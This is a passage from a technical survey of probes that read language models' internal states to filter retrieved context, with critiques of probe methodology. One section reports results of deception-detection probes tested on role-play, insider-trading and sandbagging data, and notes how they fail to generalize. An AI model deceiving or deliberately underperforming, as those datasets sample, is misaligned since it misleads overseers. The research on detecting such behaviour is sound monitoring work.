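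Mistral's loss on the easy set is the most puzzling result, because the probe kept nearly every useful passage and F1 still fell by 4.2 points. Jin and colleagues suggest that a single metric doesn't capture the system's full advantage, but the full prompt scored higher on that metric. More likely, some deleted passages were helping, for example by confirming the answer, even though they were labeled as not useful.

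The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary filter based on search scores or shared words, so it's unclear how much of END's benefit requires access to the model's internal signals.

### Reading the judgement or asking for it

On the real questions, END scored 2.8 points higher on average than asking the model to judge each passage. Most of that gap comes from the easy Natural Questions set, where asking for these judgments lowered Qwen's score by 10 points and Mistral's by 13 compared with the full prompt. Presumably these models rejected passages that contained the answer.

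On the hardest passwords, asking the model to judge each passage worked better than END for Qwen and Mistral, but much worse for Llama. A model that judges each passage can reject all 12 distractors, while END always keeps two or three of them. The methods therefore differ both in where they get the judgement and in how many passages they keep. A fairer comparison would rank the passages by the probability that the model answers "yes" and keep the top 30%, as END does.

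### What END costs

Jin and colleagues estimate the cost for ten passages of $L$ tokens each, on the assumption that computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. The full prompt then costs $(10L)^2 = 100L^2$. END runs 13 of 32 layers on everything and all the layers on three passages:

$$\frac{13}{32}(10L)^2 + (3L)^2 \approx 40.6L^2 + 9L^2 = 49.6L^2$$

By the same method, asking the model costs $104L^2$, on the assumption that it accepts two passages.

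But END processes the passages separately in its first pass, so tokens in one passage never attend to tokens in another. Ten separate passages cost $10L^2$, not $100L^2$, which changes the estimate to

$$\frac{13}{32} \times 10L^2 + (3L)^2 \approx 4.1L^2 + 9L^2 = 13.1L^2$$

Asking the model then costs $10L^2 + (2L)^2 = 14L^2$. Both methods look far cheaper than the full prompt, and END's advantage over asking shrinks from about half to 7%. (It would be larger if both kept three passages, because asking would then cost $19L^2$.)

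The quadratic assumption is also too simple, because only attention compares pairs of tokens. The rest of each layer processes tokens one by one, so its compute grows in proportion to length. If that part dominated, the full prompt would take 10 units of compute, END 7.1 and asking 12.

The measured times for Llama-3-8B, using an efficient implementation of attention, show a much smaller saving than $13.1L^2$ against $100L^2$:

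| Prompt length | Full prompt | END |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 1.23 s | 1.48 s |
| 8,000 tokens | 1.85 s | 1.32 s |
| 16,000 tokens | 3.00 s | 1.89 s |
| 32,000 tokens | 6.17 s | 3.11 s |

END is slower on the shortest prompts and about twice as fast on the longest. END took longer on 4,000 tokens than on 8,000, so the first row probably includes some fixed overhead or noise. With the 80-layer Llama-3-70B, where 13 layers are a smaller share of the work, END was faster even at 4,000 tokens (5.0 seconds versus 6.4). Jin and colleagues did not time the method that asks the model.

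### Choosing text for a different model

END uses the same model to score the passages and to answer, so it may seem to rely on the model's own judgement. *Sentinel* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a probe on the attention of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to select sentences for larger models to answer from.

For each sentence, the probe gets 336 numbers, one for each attention head in the small model. Each number is the share of that head's attention from the last prompt token to the context that falls on the sentence. The probe is a logistic regression like those described earlier. Zhang and colleagues trained it on questions that the model answered correctly only when given the passage, and labelled the sentences containing the answer as useful. They shuffled the sentences so that the probe couldn't rely on their position.

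They then cut the documents in twelve long-context tasks to 2,000 tokens of selected sentences. Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell from 36.3 on the full documents to 35.9 on the selected sentences, though it rose from 30.3 to 31.3 on the three Chinese tasks. The stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell further, from 43.1 to 40.8. When an 8-billion-parameter model selected the sentences instead, Qwen averaged 37.3 and DeepSeek matched its full-document score of 43.1.

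Qwen2.5-7B can't have used a separate network's attention, so any gains it made on the Chinese tasks came from a shorter, cleaner prompt. This could also explain END's gains, since a model can benefit from a filter whether or not it computes anything like the filter's signal.

The probe's selection depends on the question. On 100 questions about scientific papers, with only 256 tokens kept, F1 was 29.6 when the probe got the right question and 6.9 when it got another question about the same paper. A filter that just kept the most informative sentences would not lose that much. The learned weights also mattered. Using the small model's raw attention, without a trained probe, led to an average of only 28.7 with Qwen2.5-7B.

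A model also cannot use a sentence that was deleted by mistake. SelfElicit, a method by Liu and colleagues, marks important sentences and leaves the rest of the context in place, so the model can still use a sentence that the method missed. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 66.3% of questions correctly when it copied out the evidence itself, about two points below its score with SelfElicit. Copying also took longer, averaging 1.67 seconds per question over four question sets, compared with 0.26 with SelfElicit and 0.22 with neither.

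### Stopping when the model has read enough

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Stop*, used internal signals to decide how much of the context a model should read. Their system feeds the context to the model in steps of 10%. After each step, small classifiers predict from the model's activations whether the text so far is enough to answer the question. If so, the model answers and skips the rest. The system stores the activations for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to recompute them.

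Xie and colleagues labelled each stretch of context as sufficient if it included the last piece of information needed for the answer. They trained a linear probe on every attention head, chose the five heads whose probes predicted the label best, and trained eight classifiers on each. The system averages the predictions of the best four classifiers and stops when the average passes a threshold. In Llama-3.2-1B, the most informative heads were mostly in the middle layers.

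The table compares this system with asking the model after each step whether it has enough information. The detection columns give the F1 score for judging whether the information is sufficient. The accuracy columns give the share of questions answered correctly on contexts of 500 to 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Detection, classifiers | Detection, asking | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, classifiers | Accuracy, asking |
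|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.3 | 52.6 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 8.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 89.8 | 69.7 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.2 | 78.3 | 44.0 | 46.3 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.1 | 83.1 | 56.1 | 59.5 | 59.1 |
| Average | 89.1 | 70.9 | 37.9 | 39.2 | 35.8 |

About half of the labels were "sufficient", so always answering "sufficient" would give an F1 of 67. Asking the smallest model whether the context was sufficient did worse than that, and asking the 8-billion-parameter model did barely better. The classifiers worked about equally well at every model size. But for the two larger models, the final accuracy was nearly the same whichever method decided when to stop.

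On average, the classifiers cut the number of tokens by a quarter (a factor of 1.33) and raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 3.4%, relative to the starting accuracy, while the researchers' slides, *Language Models (Mostly) Know When to Stop Reading*, give it as 1.3%. Almost all of the gain comes from the two larger models. The 70-billion-parameter model's gain comes from questions that combine several pieces of information, where accuracy rose from 37.1% to 43.8%.

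Xie and colleagues suggest that cutting the text short helps because the key information is then more likely to be near the end, where models use it better. The method can't remove a distracting passage that comes before the useful one. In the Monterey example, it could skip the film trivia only if the Hendrix passage came first.

The system also stops later than it needs to. The answers were spread roughly evenly through the contexts, so a perfect detector checking every 10% would read about 55% of the text on average, whereas this system read 75%. Some caution makes sense, because stopping too early loses the answer and reading further only wastes computation.

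On contexts of up to about 40,000 tokens, the benefit was smaller. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 30.8% with 1.27 times fewer tokens. BM25, the word-matching formula, reached 30.5% while cutting a similar share of the text. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average time per question fell from 9.0 to 8.1 seconds. Asking the model was more accurate than using the classifiers here (37.6% against 36.5%) but took 10.5 seconds, longer than reading everything. For contexts of about 1,000 tokens, reading everything was faster than checking along the way.

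### Detecting conflicts with the model's memory

Two further systems use internal signals to make different decisions about retrieved text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes ProbeRAG, which aims to make a model follow its context even when the context contradicts what it has memorised. The system works in three stages:

1. GPT-4o breaks the context into single-fact statements. A separate text-similarity model compares each with the question and keeps the ten closest.
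2. The answering model processes each remaining statement. A probe reads its hidden state and predicts whether the statement conflicts with the model's memory. The probe is a three-layer neural network, so it isn't linear.
3. The system puts markers around the conflicting statements. Fine-tuning has taught the answering model to pay more attention to marked text.

The probe therefore doesn't judge usefulness, and the models that discard irrelevant text are outside the answering model.

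With Llama-3.1-8B, ProbeRAG raised exact-match accuracy from 49.0% to 91.7% on the single-step questions of ConFiQA, whose passages contain deliberately altered facts. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the probe, since a version without the probe that still discarded statements and fine-tuned the model reached 86.4%. The fine-tuning examples also came from ConFiQA, although not from its test questions.

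On FaithEval, which the model was not fine-tuned on, the probe mattered more. F1 was 66.9 with the ordinary context, 61.7 with ProbeRAG without its probe, and 74.4 with the full system. F1 also rose with the probe's accuracy, from 60.3 with a random probe to 65.7 with one that was 56% accurate and 74.4 with one that was 87% accurate. Removing the probe also leaves the attention training with no marked text to work on, so comparing the system with and without the probe measures the combined effect of the probe and the attention training.

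These tests count an answer as correct when it follows the passage, even if the passage is false. If someone edits the Hendrix passage to name Pete Townshend, for example, ProbeRAG should answer "Townshend". Following the passage is useful when the documents are more up to date than the model, but if a search system returns a false passage, the same mechanism would direct more attention to the falsehood.

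### Deciding whether to search again

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, built a controller that uses internal signals to decide whether to retrieve passages. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, first answers from memory. A detector then uses the model's hidden states, token probabilities, attention and the size of each layer's contribution to estimate the probability that this answer is correct. If the estimate is at least 0.6, the controller returns the answer. Otherwise it fetches three passages, the model answers again, and a second detector scores the new answer. This can happen up to four times, with new passages each time. If no answer reaches 0.6, the controller returns the one with the highest score.

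One question was which gemstone the Moonstone is in Wilkie Collins's novel. The model answered "Moonstone" from memory, which the detector scored at 0.57. After a search, it answered "Diamond", which is correct and scored 0.90.

Averaged over six question sets, exact-match accuracy was 40.8% with the controller, 37.0% with a single search for every question, and 23.9% with no search. The next-best controller, Probing-RAG, reached 37.7%. The gain over a single search ranged from 9.6 points on one set of multi-step questions to 0.1 on TriviaQA, where one search was usually enough. With Gemma 4 as the model, average accuracy rose from 26.1% to 31.9%.

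The controller generated 3.6 answers per question on average, so extra searching may explain part of the gain. The comparison doesn't include a version that searches as often but chooses among the answers without a detector. More computation alone isn't enough, though, since a rival system generated 13.6 answers per question and reached only 34.6%.

Unlike END's probe, these detectors judge an answer the model has already written. Blanking the answer's tokens lowered the area under the ROC curve the most, but only from 0.93 to 0.92. Liu, Tang and Tung conclude that the signal is concentrated in those tokens, but the small drop shows that other tokens carried much of the same information. Some of that information may still come from the answer, because the features for the question and passage tokens include how much attention the answer's tokens gave them.

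The researchers also tested whether the text alone was enough to predict correctness, a control that END lacks. They trained a 110-million-parameter language model to make this prediction from the question, passage and answer. On the kinds of question it was trained on, it scored nearly as well as the detector (0.90 against 0.93). On Natural Questions, which neither had trained on, it scored 0.62 and the detector scored 0.90.

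The detector's attention features favour answers that appear word for word in the retrieved text, whether or not those answers are correct, which is a weakness when passages are distracting. On Natural Questions, 45% of the model's wrong answers appeared in the retrieved text, and whenever the attention features changed the detector's verdict on one of these answers, they changed it from "wrong" to "correct".

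## What a probe's accuracy does not establish

A probe's high score can have several explanations. The probe may have learned the task from its labels, or it may follow a cue that usually accompanies usefulness. It may work only on data like its training data. Even if the probe detects usefulness itself, the language model may not use that information. Liu, Tang and Tung compared their signal with a model given only the text, but few other studies of useful context do this.

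### Learning the task from the labels

Jin and colleagues tested whether their probe solves the task by itself by giving it a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates today's chat models, for the part of speech of each word, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. "Guitar" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag of each word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

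$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural network scores 97.3% on the real task and the linear probe scores 97.2%, but the network can also memorise almost any labelling, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it still gets 71.2% on meaningless labels.

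Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. Comparing probes across layers to find where usefulness appears carries the same risk.

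Hewitt and Liang's random-label control doesn't carry over directly to passages, because it relies on the same words occurring in the training and test data. If all the passages for a question stay on one side of the split, a probe has nothing to memorise that would help on the test questions, and it will score near chance on random labels however flexible it is. Jiang shuffled labels between whole sequences, and the control probes stayed within 0.003 of the baseline. A control like this can expose a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't measure how much the probe could learn by itself. Belinkov (2021) likewise notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that control tasks suit properties of single words and extend less clearly to whole sentences.

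One solution is to shuffle labels among examples that share a feature that does repeat, such as position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from one chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising how far along a state was. In one control, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between states and labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes beat their controls.

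For retrieved passages, the repeating element could be the source. If encyclopedia articles are useful more often than forum posts, a probe could gain accuracy by recognising an encyclopedia's style. A control that shuffles the labels among passages from the same source would keep that advantage and remove any other. The gap in accuracy between the real probe and the control would then show how much the probe gets from something other than the source.

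The control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap, called selectivity, made it look like the worst probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests pointed the other way. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that hidden states can't contain anything that helps with random labels. The objection is reasonable, because hidden states that clearly distinguish words make it easier for a probe to memorise a tag for each.

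*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as the standard check and takes a high value to mean that the network encodes the property. But high selectivity does not show that a network encodes usefulness, because a probe that detected only shared words would also be highly selective. It would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

### Cues that accompany usefulness

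Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how far a probe can get on such cues alone. They worked with ResNet50, a network that classifies images, and 148 concepts such as "horse" and "car". For each concept, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on 50 images that contain the concept and 50 that don't.
2. Run the probe on further images without the concept, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels as containing it.
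3. Train a second probe that treats these 50 errors as the positive examples. It never sees the concept during training.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which contain the concept.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained without examples of the concept averaged 74%, where chance is 50%. So features that merely accompany a concept were enough for 24 of the 31 points above chance. The weights of the two probes also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two different concepts that tend to occur in the same rooms.

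Some of this overlap comes from the design, since the second probe learns from the first one's mistakes. The training sets were also so small that a linear probe could separate every one of them perfectly, so training did little to favor the concept over features that usually appear with it. Probes for useful passages often have more examples, but they can also learn such features instead of the concept. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes language-model probes for whether a statement is true that failed on negated statements, presumably because they had learned something that correlated with truth in the training data.

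The same procedure would work on passages. A researcher could collect the distracting passages that a probe scores as useful, train a second probe to separate them from the other distracting passages, and test it on passages that are actually useful. If the second probe did nearly as well as the first, most of the first probe's score would come from features that useful passages share with the misclassified distracting ones.

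A simpler test is a surface baseline, which trains the same kind of classifier without any hidden states. For each pair of question and passage, it would receive a few numbers:

- a word-matching score such as BM25, or a plain count of shared words;
- the similarity between question and passage according to a separate text-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning;
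- the length of the passage.

The baseline would use the same training questions, test questions and metric as the probe. The first two numbers matter because they compare the question with the passage. A classifier that only counts words in the prompt gives each word a fixed weight, so it can't detect that "Monterey" appears in both. A probe could therefore beat that classifier just by detecting word overlap.

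The comparison is most informative on the questions where the baseline fails. Suppose the baseline keeps the useful passage for 900 of 1,000 questions and the probe keeps it for 950. The probe loses only 50 useful passages, so it must have kept at least 50 of the 100 that the baseline lost. A probe that measured only shared words would have lost nearly all of those 100.

A probe's results can depend heavily on the test data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes probes trained to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones in four model families. The training prompts came from XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The baselines used only the text's single words, word pairs, short character sequences or length. On XSTest, the probes' AUC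 was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text-only classifier's. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the lead was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged as unsafe 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt looks harmful.

Passages could be paired in the same way as the XSTest prompts. One invented passage could state that Hendrix burned his guitar at Monterey but not at Woodstock, and its partner that he burned it at Woodstock but not at Monterey. Both contain the same words, but only the first supports the answer, so a probe that told such pairs apart could not rely on word counts alone.

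### Scores on new data

Probes can lose a lot of accuracy when the data change, even if the new data still contain what they are looking for. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect deception in role-play scenarios and applied it to three other sets. They compared it with probes trained on examples from each of those sets. The scores are AUCs:

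| Test data | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the same kind of data as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming an earlier account | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Insider trading, reporting | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately poor performance) | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The right-hand column shows that the hidden states contained the distinction in all three cases, so the role-play probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over. Yoo and Skapars then broke the role-play activations into their 100 main directions of variation. A probe trained only on role-play, using the right 8 to 15 of these directions, nearly matched the probes trained on the new data. It reached about 0.93 on the insider trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging.

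Finding these directions, however, required labelled examples from the new data, so the result shows that transferable directions exist but does not give a way to find them in advance. When a language model picked the directions from descriptions of what each one seemed to represent, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one training set.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found the same pattern in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes worked when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but the relation between hidden states and correctness seemed to change across kinds of data, especially for long answers.

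A probe's raw score can fall because the new data contain less of the information, not because of a flaw in the probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used probes to read two quantities from models trained on a statistical prediction task. On shifted data, the share of variation that the probes explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 for one quantity and to 0.34 for the other. The models' own predictions also became much worse. Their error was within 3% of the lowest achievable on the original data, but 2.1 to 2.6 times the lowest achievable on the shifted data. The paper argues for reporting each score relative to a floor and a ceiling.

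For useful passages, the surface baseline would be a sensible floor and a probe trained on the new question set would be the ceiling. Jin and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this comparison, with random selection as the floor. Transferred between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, their probe had a recall of about 0.9, compared with 0.30 for chance and about 0.96 for a probe trained on the new question set. The transferred probe therefore kept about nine-tenths of the possible gain over chance. A surface baseline would raise the floor and could make that fraction much smaller.

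*Legible Failures* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It trained a probe to catch errors in which a model links an entity in its context to the wrong obligation, then tested it without retraining on unfamiliar vocabulary, new distracting text or a different amount of interfering material. Under each of these changes, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, with an average lead of 0.100. With two changes at once, it kept its lead in five of the six. These shifts are milder than a move from role-play to insider trading, because the task stays the same.

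Changes in length are harder for probes to handle. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that these probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations. A probe trained on one short passage at a time may therefore fail on a prompt that contains twenty. END avoids this change in length by running each passage separately.

A probe's accuracy on one version of a model does not establish its accuracy on a later version. Tsatsos applied probes trained on base models, unchanged, to further-trained versions of those models. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. However, Huq and colleagues' probe for whether passages suffice to answer a question failed after instruction training. Sufficiency is much closer to usefulness than harmfulness is, so anyone relying on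 a usefulness probe should retest it after each model update.

### Information the model doesn't use

Researchers train the probe after the model and separately from it, so the probe's success can't show what the model does with the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states.

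Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, approximated some of a network's computation with a large set of simple features, then traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next word. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features that mattered only to a probe for toxic text lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features that mattered only to the next word changed that word in every case but barely changed the probe's score, which was 101.8.

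The separation was less clean for a probe that detects true statements. Removing the features that only the probe used changed the next word in 25% of cases, and removing the features that the probe shared with next-word prediction changed it in 67%.

These experiments don't show that models ignore toxicity or truth in general, because the next word in the chosen prompts may not depend on either. In one of the paper's examples, a report quotes a toxic message and the natural continuation is that the platform "removed" it. The correct answer to a retrieval question does depend on which passage is useful, so the two sets of features could overlap more there. Repeating the analysis with a probe for useful passages would test this.

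*Legible Failures* comes closer to testing whether models use the information a probe finds. When the probe and the model's output disagreed, the researchers shifted the model's activations towards the probe's answer, which they could do without knowing the correct one. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested. The models could therefore use the information once the researchers had strengthened it, although they had not used it well enough on their own.

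### Information a linear probe misses

A linear probe's low score also doesn't show that the hidden state lacks the information. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 when the question asks for a person and −1 when it asks for a date, and another is +1 when the passage names a person and −1 when it gives a date. If a passage is useful exactly when the two numbers match, the useful combinations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the others are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe uses a weighted sum, which gives the two useful combinations opposite scores and does the same to the other two. If all four are equally common, the probe's AUC is exactly 0.5, while a probe that multiplied the two numbers would always be right.

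A more flexible probe could succeed by comparing pieces of information in the hidden state that the model itself may not have compared at that layer. Hewitt and Liang's neural network probes were flexible enough to fit random labels too. A nonlinear probe is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a linear one has missed something, but its success is weaker evidence that the model has worked out the answer.

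The information may also sit at a token that the probe doesn't read, such as the passage's own tokens when the question comes first.

### An agent that needs its history

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these alternatives in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools, and its history grows with every step. They asked whether the hidden state just before the next step shows that the agent should condense its older history, or that it needs evidence no longer in its context. A language model labeled the 72,912 decision points they used, which came from tasks built on 600 questions.

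The researchers kept all decision points from one question on the same side of the split and repeated the split five times. The table compares the AUCs of probes on Qwen3.5-9B with those of classifiers that had no access to hidden states. "Recent text" is the task description and the last two rounds of interaction.

| What the classifier reads | Should condense history | Needs removed evidence |
|---|---|---|
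| Length, number of turns and last tool used | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Word counts of the recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Embedding of the recent text | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Hidden state after the recent text | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Hidden state after the full history | 0.831 | 0.765 |

The case is strong for removed evidence. The hidden-state probe outperforms the best control by about 0.15, and the gap is nearly the same when both use only the recent text. The second comparison matters because Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the text controls had less input than their main probe.

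The evidence is weaker for condensing. Length and turn count already predict much of the label, and the probe's lead of 0.073 over them is not large next to the variation between splits (standard deviations of 0.036 for the probe and 0.056 for the control). The labels also come from another language model, so a high score means that the hidden states predict that model's labels, which may not match what the agent needs.

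Wang and colleagues also checked whether a linear probe at the last token missed much information. A neural network with about a million weights did no better than the linear probe, which has 4,097. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens did worse, at 0.712 and 0.696. They say their claims are about prediction, not about what causes the agent's behaviour, which matches their evidence.

### Which checks the studies of context ran

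The table lists the checks in the main studies of how models handle context. An empty cell means the check is not among a study's main experiments. "Prompt only" means the researchers used the signal to remove text but did not change the model's activations. Two studies, GemFilter and the patching study by Liu, Mao and Wen, trained no probe, so they had no training questions to keep apart. Only Jin and colleagues tried an untrained network or removed the question. Two studies have a surface baseline. Slobodkin and colleagues' baseline is weak because it uses a first-layer hidden state, which can't encode a comparison between a question and a passage.

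| Study | Untrained network | Question removed | Surface baseline | Test questions kept apart | New data | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slobodkin and colleagues | | | First layer only | Separate test set | New probe for each question set | Erasure in the last layer |
| Lu and colleagues | | | | Separate documents and pairs | | |
| Shi, Ming and colleagues (GemFilter) | | | | No probe | Layer chosen on one test, used on another | Prompt only |
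| Jin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Between two question sets | Prompt only |
| Liu, Mao and Wen | | | | No probe | Second question set, two more models | Patching and switching off heads |
| Bernardelle and colleagues | | | | Yes | Between languages | |
| Wang and colleagues | | | Length, tools and text | Yes | Agent tasks from other domains | Prompt only |
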